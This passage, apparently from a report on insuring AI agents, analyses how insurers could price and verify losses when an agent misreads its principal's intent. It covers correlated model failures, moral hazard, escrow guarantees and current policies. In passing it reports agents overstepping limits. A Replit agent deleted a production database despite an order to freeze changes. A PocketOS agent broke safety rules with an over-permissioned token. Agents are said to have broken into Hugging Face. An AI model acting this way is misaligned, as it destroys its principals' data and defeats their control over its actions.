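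The 199-in-200 standard has an odd weakness. If the chance of the faulty update were 0.4 per cent instead of 1, the money needed would drop to about 29,000 dollars, and the insurer would go bankrupt when the update came. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, use a measure that always reflects a rare disaster. Their premium for a task with loss *L* is

*P* = (1 + *θ*) E[*L*] + *λ* CVaR₉₅(*L*),

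where E[*L*] is the expected loss, *θ* is the ordinary loading, CVaR₉₅ is the average loss in the worst 5 per cent of cases, and *λ* sets how heavily to charge for those cases. Applied to the whole year's bookings with *λ* at 0.3, the last term comes to about 7,700 dollars for independent errors and 54,000 with the faulty update.

But when the formula is applied to one booking at a time, it gives the same premium whether bookings fail separately or together, because each booking's chance of failing is the same either way. Xu and colleagues therefore want a separate layer of cover for failures that a model update causes everywhere at once. In their simulations, pricing more cautiously by raising *λ* from 0.3 to 1 increased the share of cases in which premiums covered claims and expenses from 23.8 to 79.8 per cent, but fewer customers bought the more expensive cover.

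### Why more customers of the same model don't help

Insurers normally reduce uncertainty by adding customers. If errors are independent and the number of bookings grows from 10,000 to a million, the standard deviation falls from 28 cents per booking to about 3 cents. With the faulty update, it falls only from $7.77 to $7.76.

Xu and colleagues give the general result. Let *q* be the yearly chance of the shared failure, *a* the average loss per booking in a normal year and *b* the average in a bad one. As the number of bookings grows, the variance of the average loss approaches

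*q*(1 − *q*)(*b* − *a*)².

Here *q* is 0.01, *a* is 2 dollars and *b* is 80, so the variance approaches 60.2 and its square root approaches 7.76. The number of bookings doesn't appear in the formula. A million bookings on the same model would just turn a loss of 800,000 dollars into one of 80 million.

Insuring customers of other models does help. If the insurer spread its bookings evenly over four models whose faulty updates were independent, the standard deviation would halve. But it can't spread them very widely, because three providers account for over 80 per cent of the market, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report whose lead author works for a company that insures AI agents. Trout and colleagues point out that each provider runs several families of models and that most application developers keep a second provider in reserve. These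 alternatives protect customers well against an outage, which everyone notices, but less well against a model that has started to misread requests while still producing valid tickets.

For now, Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses that start with a failure of the underlying model. In the example, this would bring the premium back to about 2 dollars but leave the customers with the 800,000-dollar loss. The exclusion is also hard to apply, because without good logs nobody can tell whether the model or the travel company's own settings caused a bad booking.

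Insurers and customers can even dispute how many losses occurred. Suppose a policy has a deductible (the part of each loss that the customer bears) of 100 dollars and a limit of 50,000 dollars, both per event. The insurer pays 50,000 dollars if the faulty update counts as one event, but 600,000 dollars (300 for each event) if it counts as 2,000. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, billions of dollars depended on whether the destruction of the Twin Towers counted as one event or two. Trout and colleagues suggest that AI policies specify when several losses count as one.

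### Berliner's nine criteria

Insurers often judge a new risk by nine criteria that Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, published in 1982. In October 2025 the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, applied them to generative AI and found that maximum possible loss, average loss and information asymmetry stood out as problems. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts these three as failures and five more as under strain. The Geneva Association calls its ratings subjective, and they cover risks as different as copyright suits and wrong diagnoses. The intent gap in a narrow task such as booking travel looks easier to insure on several criteria and harder on one.

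Losses should occur at random. Afroze (2026), in *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners*, asks whether it is bad luck or bad design when a hiring tool trained on biased data discriminates. The same question applies when an agent misreads a booking request. If the agent always takes "the trip" to mean the earliest one in the calendar, a traveller with two trips who wants to change the later one is sure to suffer a loss. But she doesn't know that when she writes the request, so the loss is still an accident to her. It is harder to call the loss random when she knows that her request is vague and sends it anyway.

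The maximum possible loss has to be small enough for the insurer to bear. CSIS judges that generative AI doesn't meet this condition because one defect can affect thousands of companies. For bookings, a spending cap limits much of the loss. If each ticket is capped at 1,000 dollars, 10,000 useless tickets waste at most 10 million dollars. If the agent can also read the company's mailbox, the spending cap no longer limits the total loss.

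Insurers base premiums on the average loss, so it should be reasonably stable. The losses that CSIS lists for generative AI range from 812 Canadian dollars, for a refund policy that Air Canada's chatbot invented, to 1.5 billion US dollars, for a copyright settlement. A premium based on the average of such figures would be a guess. Losses from wasted plane tickets vary far less, which makes them easier to price.

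Losses should also be frequent enough to count. Fifty bad bookings a year would be enough, if anyone recorded them as such. The benchmarks can't replace those records, because they don't measure how often ordinary requests contain a gap.

Another problem is information asymmetry, where one side knows things that the other can't check. CSIS considers this the most fundamental failure, because insurers can't see which models their customers use or how they control them. The intent gap makes this worse, because an insurer that monitored every step the agent took still wouldn't know what the traveller wanted.

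Premiums must be high enough for the insurer and low enough for the customer. Suppose an agent saves the sales manager 15 minutes, worth $5. She might pay $2.06 to insure the booking, but at $8.96 she would do better to book the flight herself. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) reaches a similar result for the failure of a shared model. It finds that the failure is random enough, but that losses aren't independent and no customer would pay a premium that reflected the worst case.

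Coverage limits also have to be acceptable to both the insurer and the policyholder. A limit of $1,000 per booking would satisfy most travellers, but not a company whose agent signs supply contracts.

The last two criteria are that cover shouldn't work against public policy, and that the law must permit it and be clear enough for insurers to price it. An insurer could reasonably compensate people who lost their places in a gym class to someone else's agent, but not protect a user who had told the agent to get in by any means. Refund insurance is legal, but courts haven't settled who pays when an agent misreads its user, so an insurer that covers a company's liability can't yet say which losses the company will have to bear.

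### Moral hazard

Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care once someone else bears the loss. Without insurance, the sales manager in the earlier example spends 1.6 hours writing her briefing and still expects to lose 20 dollars. If an insurer covers 80 per cent of her losses, even the first minute of writing saves her no more than her time is worth, so she writes nothing. The expected loss rises to 100 dollars, and the insurer pays 80 of it, rather than the 16 it might have expected from her uninsured losses.

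The usual remedies are to leave part of the loss with the customer or to monitor the customer, and each reduces the need for the other. In Delegation Risk Framework's *The Insurer's Dilemma*, a fictional dialogue with made-up figures, an insurer lets a fully transparent client bear as little as 10 per cent of a loss but requires a client she can't monitor to bear at least 70 per cent.

Insurers have an advantage with delegated tasks because they can read the manager's briefing to see how careful she was. An insurer could offer a lower premium for requests that state a fare limit and a deadline. It can't so easily reward her for thinking of the visa, unless visas are already listed on the form.

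The travel company also needs a reason to be careful. If an insurer repays every refund, the company has less reason to pay for an agent that asks good questions. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* considers moral hazard a small problem for failures of a shared model, since the insured companies can't influence the model's provider. But that also means their premiums give the provider no direct reason to test its updates.

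### Adverse selection

Suppose half of an insurer's customers write clear requests and have a failure rate of 0.2 per cent, while the other half have a rate of 0.8 per cent. The expected loss per booking is $0.80 for the first group and $3.20 for the second. The insurer can't tell them apart, so it charges everyone $2. If the clear writers won't pay more than $1.50, they leave, and the insurer has to charge the others $3.20. This is adverse selection, in which a single price drives away the customers who cost the insurer least.

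In Xu and colleagues' simulated market, a flat price for each AI product made customers with little at stake overpay by $17,000 to $20,000 per task, while some financial firms underpaid by up to $55,000. The low-stakes customers left, and the price rose. Real buyers may behave similarly. In a Geneva Association survey, businesses that used generative AI heavily or had already had a serious incident were more interested in insurance than other businesses.

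Xu and colleagues propose insuring an agent only in a defined role, with a fixed kind of task, limited permissions and a record of comparable jobs, and pricing each job by what it puts at risk. A restaurant booking and a bank transfer would then have different prices, but two travellers who send identical requests would pay the same, even if one will accept any route and the other refuses to change planes in Chicago. The second traveller knows that her tastes are unusual and that she seldom mentions them, so she has more reason to buy the policy.

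Afroze proposes making cover compulsory for large users so that the careful ones can't leave. The proposal is based on the clubs through which shipowners have insured one another since 1855. Companies in one sector would pay into a shared pool, and those with better safety practices would pay less. The pool would deal well with adverse selection, but it wouldn't help with the faulty update if all its members used the same AI model, since they would all claim in the same month.

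### Models that change faster than loss records

To estimate a failure rate to within 10 per cent of its true value, with 95 per cent confidence, an insurer needs records of about 385 failures. At 50 failures a year, collecting them takes nearly eight years, and by then the model that made the early bookings will have been replaced. Zhu (2026), in *Insurance of Agentic AI*, calls the risk non-stationary, meaning that past losses come from a different risk from the one the insurer is pricing.

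According to an index by Trout and colleagues, reported AI incidents doubled each year from 2023 to 2025 while use grew by about 350 per cent a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by roughly 80 per cent over the two years. They warn that the data are noisy and combine very different incidents. On these figures, an insurer that set its 2025 prices from the 2023 rate would have charged about five times too much. Over a similar period the worst cases became more serious, from an invented refund policy to lawsuits over deaths, so the same insurer might also have set aside too little for large claims.

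A big insurer can solve half of this problem. With a million bookings a year, it would see 385 failures within a month, soon enough to adjust its price to each new model. But it can't learn the chance of a faulty update that way, because there are only a few updates a year. Ten years without a disaster would happen about 90 per cent of the time if the yearly chance of one were 1 per cent, and about 60 per cent of the time if it were 5 per cent.

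Trout and colleagues say that nuclear insurers rated accidents accurately by the 1970s with very little data, partly because their own engineers carried out inspections. The equivalent for an AI agent is direct testing. A company could run 1,000 sample requests after every update. About 5 would normally fail, but about 200 would fail after the faulty update, so the company would discover the fault within hours. Even if it took a week to notice, it would lose about 15,000 dollars instead of 800,000. Catching the fault early would reduce the capital the insurer needs far more than a better estimate of the 1 per cent would.

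Somebody has to know that the model was updated, though. Zhu drafts a clause that requires customers to report changes that materially increase the risk, such as giving an agent new permissions. But in the example, the provider changes the model, possibly without telling anyone.

### A claim that only the claimant can confirm

Every policy defines a trigger, the event that obliges the insurer to pay, and someone other than the claimant must be able to check that it happened. An adjuster can inspect the ruins after a fire, but when an agent books a ticket the traveller didn't intend, the adjuster finds a valid ticket, a log of how the agent bought it, and the traveller's statement that she wanted something else.

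Existing definitions don't avoid this problem. Trout and colleagues list "alignment failures" among the risks of AI agents and define them as departures from what the developer or customer intended. Zhu's sample clause pays when a system "materially departs from intended performance", and he warns insurers to define that phrase carefully to avoid disputes over a vendor's advertising. An agent that buys road shoes for a trail runner has performed as intended if the phrase refers to the product's documentation. If it refers to what the runner intended, the adjuster still has to ask her what she meant.

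Better records help establish what an agent did. Zhu would make payment conditional on the customer's keeping prompts, access logs, model versions and approvals. Li, an actuary, explains in a short article, *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, that insurers want these records because an agent's actions are often hard to reconstruct and the same agent may behave differently next time. But like the signed mandates, even complete records wouldn't show what the runner left out.

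She can also restate her intent after seeing the result. She may be lying, she may sincerely remember having wanted trail shoes all along because the mud has since made the need for them obvious, or she may have had no view until the box arrived. The adjuster can't tell from her statement which of these is true.

False claims could more than double the premium. Suppose that, besides the 50 bookings that went against intent, another 300 travellers are unhappy with theirs for other reasons, such as a changed plan or a cheaper fare seen later. If one in five of those 300 files a claim, the insurer pays 110 claims instead of 50, and the pure premium rises from 2 dollars to 4.40. Travellers who would never file a false claim then pay more than twice their expected loss, which gives them a reason to leave.

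Xu and colleagues' formula for the insurer's expected payment treats doubt in the opposite way. In words, it is

chance of a claim × *v* × share the insurer pays × average loss above the deductible and up to the limit,

where *v*, between 0 and 1, stands for how well the records tie the loss to the agent. Take a 0.5 per cent chance of a 400-dollar loss, a 100-dollar deductible and an insurer that pays 80 per cent of the rest. With perfect evidence the expected payment is 1.20 dollars, and with *v* at 0.5 it is 60 cents. Weak evidence makes the cover cheaper because the insurer refuses more claims. That fits a deleted database, where the claimant has to prove the cause. If the insurer accepts the claimant's word about what she wanted, weak evidence makes the cover more expensive.

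Having customers record their intent before the agent starts would make the gap smaller, but it can't supply the trigger for the part that remains. If the runner writes "trail", the word becomes part of the specification, and the intent gap is then whatever she still hasn't written down.

Recording intent can, however, help an insurer set the price. The insurer could interview a random sample of travellers just after they send their requests, ask about hotels, airports and fares, and compare the answers with what the agents then book. These travellers would have no claim to gain from, so their answers would give a fairer estimate of the failure rate than claims do. The interviews would still miss any wish the questions didn't bring out.

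### Four triggers an insurer could use

Some departures from intent are obvious without asking the principal. Li imagines an agent at an insurance company that misreads a shared inbox and sends a binding settlement offer to the wrong claimant. An insurer could cover such cases by using the reasonable-person test that agency law applies to human agents and that Schneier and Raghavan propose for AI. A small panel would see the request, the log and the information available to the agent, but not the principal's account of what she wanted. The insurer would pay if no reasonable agent would have read the request the way this one did.

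This test covers requirements that are common knowledge, such as a usable connection or a necessary visa. It leaves private wishes at the customer's own risk, so the traveller who avoids Chicago gets nothing unless she said so. In return, claimants can't gain by changing their story. The test also limits moral hazard, because a vaguer request has more reasonable readings, which makes a claim less likely to succeed. Its weakness is that judges disagree. Even army researchers and battalion commanders disagreed about which of the same decisions matched the commander's intent. A panel costing 60 dollars a case would also add 15 per cent to the cost of a 400-dollar claim.

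The insurer can avoid judging anything by paying a fixed sum when an observable event occurs. Some farmers' insurance works this way and pays when too little rain falls, whatever happened to the crop. Afroze proposes paying fixed amounts to people whom a hiring system has discriminated against, without proof of who was at fault. For travel booked by an agent, the insurer might pay 150 dollars whenever the traveller changes the booking within a day.

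Suppose travellers change 40 of the 50 bad bookings, and also change 160 others because their plans changed. The insurer pays out 30,000 dollars, or 3 dollars per booking, but only 6,000 of it goes to people whose agent misread them. Each of them recovers 150 of the 400 dollars they lost, and the ten who noticed too late get nothing. Insurers call this mismatch between payment and loss basis risk. A traveller can also change a booking just to collect the money, whereas a farmer with rainfall insurance can't control the rain. Insuring an event outside the traveller's control, such as an airline refusing to let her board without a visa, solves that problem but covers much less. Either way, the policy insures an event that often accompanies an intent gap, and it doesn't cover any part of the gap that occurs without that event.

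Under a performance warranty, the insurer judges the agent's overall performance rather than each booking. The insurer and the travel company agree on a set of requests and the right outcome for each, and the insurer pays if the agent's failure rate on them rises above a threshold. Munich Re sells broadly similar cover for other AI systems. The set has to be large to limit payouts caused by chance. With 200 requests and a threshold of 1 per cent, an agent whose true failure rate was still 0.5 per cent would exceed the threshold about 8 per cent of the time. The set also has to stay secret, since a provider could otherwise train its model to pass.

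The warranty would catch the faulty update at once, making this large shared loss verifiable but no easier to bear. It leaves the ordinary 0.5 per cent uncovered. It also relies on what the test's designers thought travellers want instead of what each traveller wanted, so a requirement they forgot can be missed in every real booking without affecting the score. The warranty pays the company that bought it, and the runner gets nothing unless the company passes the money on.

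The remaining option is to stop asking about intent and repay any dissatisfied customer who gives back the ticket or the shoes. Travel insurers already sell "cancel for any reason" policies, which typically repay 50 to 75 per cent of a trip's cost. Leaving customers with part of the loss discourages claims over minor dissatisfaction, so the insurer doesn't need to investigate what they meant. With a 100-dollar deductible, a customer whose 400-dollar ticket is useless will claim, but one to whom a later flight is worth only 60 dollars more won't.

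Suppose full refunds would attract claims from 200 travellers who had changed their minds, in addition to the 50 whose agents misread them. The insurer would pay 100,000 dollars, or 10 dollars per booking. If the deductible reduces the 200 to 60 and the other 50 all still claim, the insurer pays 33,000 dollars, or 3.30 dollars per booking. This design covers more of the gap than any other, including wishes the principal kept private and wishes that form only when the purchase arrives. Like a shop's return policy, it redefines the gap as the buyer's regret. It also gives principals less reason to write careful instructions. In the earlier example, a manager who bore only a quarter of each loss would spend 13 minutes on her briefing instead of 1.6 hours, and the expected loss would rise from 20 dollars to 80.

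The table shows how the four would treat particular cases.

| Case | Reasonable-person test | Fixed payment if boarding is refused | Performance warranty | Refund less 100 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody thought of the visa | Pays | Pays the fixed sum | Nothing for a single failure | Repays the ticket, not the missed meeting |
| Traveller avoids Chicago but told nobody | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Pays |
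| Traveller objects to the fare only on seeing the bill | Usually nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Pays |
| Faulty update spoils 2,000 bookings | Pays, after up to 2,000 hearings | Pays only where boarding was refused | Pays the company | Pays until the yearly cap runs out |

An insurer could use refunds for small losses and a panel for large ones, because a 60-dollar hearing is expensive for a 400-dollar ticket but trivial for a 40,000-dollar contract. It could cover losses from a faulty update separately, with their own limit, and pay when a warranty is breached.

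None of them would cover a large loss caused by an unusual, unrecorded wish. Suppose an agent spends 40,000 dollars with a supplier that the company's owner had privately decided never to use again. A panel would find the purchase reasonable, and an insurer that repaid the money on the owner's word alone would soon receive claims from other buyers who simply regretted an expensive purchase.

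## Insurance and guarantee schemes for AI agents

Insurers already sell cover for mistakes by AI systems, and researchers have designed guarantees that could accompany a single task. Both are designed for failures that remain after testing and safeguards, and both depend on someone bearing the loss for a fee. A principal needs to know whether either would pay out if the agent followed an instruction that left out something the principal meant.

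### A guarantee for a single job

People who hire an AI agent today usually pay in advance and bear any loss themselves. In other trades, builders post performance bonds and online marketplaces hold a buyer's money until the goods arrive, to protect customers from such losses. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) combines these protections in the Agentic Risk Standard, a set of rules for who holds the money while an agent works and who gets it afterwards. The standard adds to a payment mandate, which shows only that the user authorized the task, by settling what happens to the money if the task goes wrong.

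In their example, a user called Andy wants to exchange 10 US dollars for Canadian dollars by a deadline.

1. Andy's AI assistant offers a fee of 50 cents to a second agent that exchanges currency. The second agent asks for 2 dollars, and both sign an agreement at that price. It records the task, the deadline and how an evaluator will judge the result.
2. The assistant puts the 2 dollars in escrow, where a third party holds the fee until the evaluator has judged the job.
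3. The exchange agent also needs Andy's 10 dollars before anyone can check its work, so it asks an underwriter to cover that money. The underwriter quotes Andy a premium of 20 cents and asks the agent for 1 dollar of collateral.
4. Once Andy has paid and the agent has locked up its dollar, the 10 dollars can go to the agent. The assistant must approve the transfer, and so must either Andy or the underwriter. If the agent refuses to post collateral, Andy can cancel or sign a statement accepting the whole risk.
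5. The agent submits the bank's receipt, and the evaluator compares it with the agreement. If the job passes, the agent gets its fee and its collateral back. If it fails, Andy gets the fee back.
6. If the policy covers the failure, Andy files a claim with the evidence. The underwriter pays his loss up to the policy's limit, and the agent may forfeit its collateral towards the cost.

If Andy lost all 10 dollars, the underwriter would pay 9 dollars after taking the collateral. With a 20-cent premium, the underwriter therefore breaks even at a failure rate of about 2.2 per cent. For a job that puts only the fee at risk, such as making a set of slides, the standard uses escrow alone.

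The evaluator judges the job by the signed agreement, which limits how far the standard can protect a customer whose agreement doesn't capture what they meant. Suppose Andy needed banknotes for a trip and the agent left the Canadian dollars in an account. The receipt matches the agreement, so the agent earns its fee and Andy has no claim. Hua and colleagues say that users receive compensation for "misalignment, or unintended outcomes", but under these rules they receive it only if the outcome breaches the written agreement. The standard lets the parties choose the evaluator and the criteria, so they could reduce this problem by appointing a panel to judge the job by what a reasonable customer would have expected.

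### What the underwriter has to work out

The standard has no formula for the premium, the collateral or the size of a loss, because these depend on the task. To test the arrangement, Hua and colleagues simulated 5,000 jobs with a simple pricing rule. Let *M* be the money at risk and *p* the underwriter's estimate of the chance of failure. The agent's provider posts collateral of

*D* = *M* / (1 + *e*^(−*s*(*p* − *m*))),

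which is half of *M* when *p* equals *m* and rises more sharply around that point when *s* is larger. The user pays a premium of

*p*(*M* − *D*)(1 + *λ*),

where *λ* is the loading. The table applies this to a 400-dollar plane ticket, with *m* at 0.2, *s* at 10 and no loading.

| Estimated chance of failure | Provider's collateral (dollars) | User's premium (dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 50 | 1.75 |
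| 5% | 73 | 16.35 |
| 15% | 151 | 37.35 |
| 60% | 393 | 4.32 |

The last premium is low because the provider would bear almost the entire loss. In the simulation, providers facing such a demand post the collateral only about 11 per cent of the time. When a provider refuses, half the users go ahead without cover and the rest abandon the job. Collateral therefore prevents some failures by stopping risky jobs from going ahead.

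The simulated agents failed 15 per cent of the time on average, and each failure cost the user the whole sum at risk. Users estimated each provider's failure rate from 100 past jobs, with some error, and bought cover if their expected loss exceeded the premium. With no loading, they bought cover for 45 per cent of jobs, and their losses fell by 61 per cent. That figure overstates the benefit because it leaves out the premiums they paid. When the loading doubled the premium, they bought cover for only 13 per cent of jobs, and losses fell by 24 per cent.

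The underwriter ended 1,412 dollars in debt when it charged no loading. A premium without loading equals the expected payout, so this shortfall was bad luck. With a 10 per cent loading, the underwriter ended 3,419 dollars ahead. The most popular underwriter lost the most, 67,483 dollars, because it misclassified every risky job as safe and so charged nothing, and users chose its cover for 82 per cent of jobs.

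Hua and colleagues didn't try to match real failure rates in their simulation, and they conclude that estimating risk will be harder than moving the money. The simulation also assumes that everyone learns whether a job really failed, which is often the point in dispute when there is an intent gap. Three of the seven authors work for companies that build payment or trading systems for agents, so they may gain if the standard is widely adopted.

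*Avatar Intelligence* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, November 2026) proposes personal agents that represent someone for long periods, with technical controls as the first layer of protection and "Agent Insurance" as the second. It lists "intent misalignment" among the failures a user could insure against, but requires policies to define failures that others can verify. It describes insurance as financial recourse, not a guarantee that the agent will do what its user wants.

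One of their examples shows how hard that requirement would be to meet. A work trip clashes with a parent-teacher meeting that the user promised weeks ago to attend, and a good agent looks for a later departure. If the agent instead clears the meeting from the calendar, its log will record this, but the user has a claim only if the policy already counted a forgotten promise as a failure.

### A plan for cover in the billions

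Guarantees like Andy's cover one job at a time. Trout and colleagues want insurers to cover whole companies that run many agents, with limits in the billions of dollars by 2030. The standalone AI policies they found have limits of up to $50 million. A company would reach the higher limits with a "tower" of policies, in which each insurer pays only for losses that exceed the coverage below it. Trout and colleagues consider this achievable only if the industry cooperates on eight tasks.

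| Task | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Incident data | Pooling records of failures and near misses |
| Catastrophe modelling | Estimating losses that strike many customers at once, and funding safeguards against them |
| Standards | Setting minimum requirements that an auditor can check |
| Contract design | Agreeing on definitions, exclusions and triggers |
| Risk selection | Testing agents and examining the controls around them |
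| Pricing | Starting from test results and usage, then adjusting for safeguards, sector and shared failures |
| Monitoring | Repeating the tests and helping customers fix what they reveal |
| Claims | Paying valid losses promptly and investigating their causes |

Most of the tasks depend on other tasks. Claims supply the incident data that insurers need for pricing and standards, but an insurer gets no claims until it has sold policies, and it can't price those well without data. Trout and colleagues call this a cold-start problem. They propose testing agents directly, which suits the intent gap fairly well, since a tester can leave a requirement out of a request and see what the agent does. Pooled incident data would help less, because a traveller with a valid but unwanted ticket, for example, may never report it.

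Their example of an alignment failure is also a poor guide to the intent gap. A coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a production database after its user told it to freeze all changes. That agent broke an instruction, whereas one that follows an incomplete instruction leaves an investigator much less to find.

The plan's lead author and two others work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which stands to gain from a larger market. AIUC also maintains one of the four standards that the report compares, and Trout and colleagues disclose this conflict of interest. Other contributors work for insurers and brokers. AIUC estimated that $200 billion of US economic output over ten years depends on insurers doing their part. It made the estimate by adjusting a country's "AI preparedness" score in an International Monetary Fund forecast, without access to the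 full model behind the forecast.

Some insurers are much less worried about AI. In August 2026, Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* reported that most insurers were clarifying how their existing cyber policies apply to AI rather than adding exclusions. Serene Davis, global head of cyber at the insurer QBE, called AI "a risk amplifier, not a fundamentally new cyber risk". Four of her QBE colleagues contributed to Trout's report.

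Some of the report's evidence for alarm is weak. It notes that nearly 50 per cent of surveyed underwriters at Lloyd's of London think their customers manage AI risk adequately, while only one in five businesses claims to have a mature system for governing autonomous agents. But a business can manage AI risk adequately without a mature system, and a business that barely uses agents doesn't need one. Davis's view is persuasive for break-ins that use AI, which cyber insurers already understand, but less reassuring about losses in which nobody breaks in.

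### What insurers sell now

Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, has insured AI systems since 2018. Michael von Gablenz, who runs that business, argues for such insurance in Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026). He says the risk that a model makes errors or hallucinates "cannot be fully avoided in any technical way", because AI systems are statistical models, which always have some uncertainty. This argument is separate from the one about intent, because a statistical model would sometimes give wrong answers even if every instruction were complete.

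Munich Re's *aiSure* page describes insurance that pays out when a model makes unexpected errors in everyday use. One version backs a performance guarantee that an AI vendor gives its customers, another covers a company's own financial losses, and a third covers legal liability. Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions* adds that limits and payouts are flexible and that a customer can receive a payment without being legally liable to anyone. For example, a vendor can guarantee that its software will catch all fraudulent transactions, and Munich Re pays for any the software misses. A carmaker can insure against its inspection system's error rate drifting above a chosen threshold.

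In both examples, the right answer, such as whether a transaction was fraudulent, doesn't depend on what the customer had in mind. But for an instruction like "buy me running shoes", somebody would have to decide in advance which shoes count as correct.

The insurer Mosaic sells a version of the performance warranty to AI vendors. *Mosaic and Munich Re introduce AI-specific insurance for developers* (Mixides, 2026) puts the maximum cover at 15 million euros, US dollars or Canadian dollars. The Royal Gazette reports that the policy pays when a system misses an accuracy target agreed between the vendor and its customer. The target could include unstated requirements if both sides put them into the test. But as with any performance warranty, buying one runner the wrong shoes would make almost no difference to the measured accuracy.

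HSB, a Munich Re company, sells AI liability insurance that covers small businesses when other people sue over injury, property damage or a violation of their rights. Reinsurance News' *Munich Re’s HSB launches AI Liability Insurance for small businesses* gives the example of a shop employee who uses a chatbot to write instructions for installing a dishwasher, which then leaks and causes extensive water damage. The policy covers the customer's claim. It wouldn't compensate the business if its own agent bought a plane ticket by mistake, because nobody else would have suffered a loss.

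Armilla, a specialist in AI insurance, covers risks such as underperformance, hallucination and intellectual property infringement, according to Reuters. Newsmax reports that Armilla tests a model for weaknesses and checks the customer's risk management before offering cover, and that it avoids medical diagnosis and mental health applications. Phil Dawson of Armilla describes a property company that tried to insure its AI agent as an ordinary employee and had to take out a special policy instead.

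Insurers can require an agent to meet AIUC's standard, AIUC-1, before they cover it. To be certified, an agent must reach set benchmarks in tests that AIUC requires every quarter. The standard also requires safeguards against hallucination, such as filters that check whether an answer is supported by its sources. These requirements make false output less likely, but such a filter can't detect a wish the principal didn't state, because the wish isn't in any source it could check.

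The broker Founder Shield offers the cover closest to the intent gap. It writes "AI malfunction and hallucination" into professional services policies and, for a higher price, can extend them to real-world mistakes such as an AI system ordering too much inventory. Suppose a shop's owner tells an agent to "stock up for the holidays" and it buys three times what the shop can sell. The loss resembles Founder Shield's example, but the insurer could argue that the agent made no mistake because the owner never gave a quantity.

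### Silent cover and the new exclusions

Trout and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, over 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to AI agents came from policies that don't mention AI, known as silent coverage. National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* gives the example of a technology company's errors policy, which might pay out when an AI tool causes a service to fail. The insurer hasn't charged for that risk, and the customer can't be sure it is covered until it makes a claim.

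Insurers have started to exclude generative AI from general liability policies. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard wording for much of the US market, issued optional exclusions that took effect in January 2026. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* describes three of them. The broadest, CG 40 47, excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation, if they arise from generative AI. CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury, and CG 35 08 applies to a company's products and completed work. The forms define generative AI as a trained system that can create content or responses, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. That definition covers both simple chatbots and agents that spend money.

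Rosanes reports in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that insurers had filed 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions by 31 July 2026, up from zero in mid-2025, and that 2,369 were in force. Some insurers have also written their own AI exclusions, and Trout and colleagues say US regulators have approved over 80 per cent of those forms.

These figures don't show how many customers have lost cover. An insurer that files the same form in 40 states creates 40 records. It also may not add the form to every policy, as the risk consultant Erin Kenneally told Hinton (2026) in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*, although she warned that many companies have lost protection without realising it. *The coverage gap*, from aicentral, reports that the insurer AIG asked for permission to exclude AI claims but told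 a regulator that it had "no plans to implement" the exclusions immediately.

The ISO exclusions remove little coverage for a principal's losses from an intent gap. General liability insurance pays for injuries and damage to other people, so it wouldn't have paid for the sales manager's unwanted ticket anyway. Exclusions in professional liability policies matter more, because those policies pay when a company's mistakes harm its clients. National Law Review quotes a Hamilton Select form that excludes any claim "in any way involving" the insured's use of generative AI. Berkley's "absolute" exclusion is broader, covering the use of AI by "any person or entity". Very broad wording can work against an insurer, since courts read an ambiguous exclusion in the customer's favour.

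Munich Re's head of AI insurance expects companies to buy back the cover they lose, according to Trout and colleagues, though Munich Re would be one of the sellers.

### A deleted database and no intruder

In April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the production databases of the company PocketOS in nine seconds. The backups were also lost, and the newest surviving copy was three months old. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026), an opinion piece, uses the case to show how such a loss can fall outside cyber insurance. Cyber policies are generally written for cases in which someone enters a system without permission. PocketOS's own agent used a valid access token, so there was no intruder and perhaps nothing to trigger a cyber policy.

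The article doesn't report what cover PocketOS had or whether it made a claim. According to the article, the agent broke safety rules and used a token with too many permissions, so the case is an imperfect example of an intent gap because at least some of the limits were on record. But an agent that followed a careless instruction, such as "clear out the old data", would raise the same problem for the insurer, since it would also have valid access and no rule would prohibit what it did.

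A policy that expressly covers AI may still pay only part of such a loss. Infosecurity Magazine warns that a company with $5 million of cyber cover might find that only $500,000 applies to an AI claim.

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Mondaq's *When AI Goes Off-Script* called it "far from clear" whether existing policies cover what an agent does on its own. Reuters reported in August that insurers including MSIG, QBE and Beazley were reviewing their cyber policies because AI systems are taking on more autonomous tasks.

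The Hugging Face case involved a break-in, but Reuters also says that an agent "acting as designed" could make an expensive decision, and that some insurers may treat this as a non-cyber event. Karthik Ramakrishnan, Armilla's chief executive, likewise thinks the hard cases are those without a conventional attacker or unauthorized access.

Kenneally's research suggests that such cases are common. She classified 357 publicly reported AI incidents from roughly April 2025 to March 2026 and found that standard cyber controls would not have helped in 329 of them, or 92 per cent. Strong passwords and software updates can keep strangers out but can't establish whether an authorized agent's decision was appropriate. The sample includes problems such as biased and harmful output, so the 92 per cent isn't an estimate of how often agents misread their principals. Kenneally's company sells evidence about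 AI risk to insurers, which gives her a reason to stress what the old controls miss.

### When the agent did as it was told

The table shows how three kinds of cover would probably respond to particular losses, judging by the published descriptions.

| Loss | aiSure | HSB's AI liability cover | Typical cyber policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| An inspection system's error rate passes the agreed threshold | Pays | Pays only if somebody suffers harm and sues | Nothing |
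| A chatbot's false instructions flood a customer's kitchen | Pays if the policy includes legal liability | Pays | Nothing |
| A hacker steals data through an agent | Probably nothing | Possibly, if people sue over their rights | Pays |
| An agent with valid access deletes its owner's database | Pays if the policy counts this as a model error | Nothing | In doubt |
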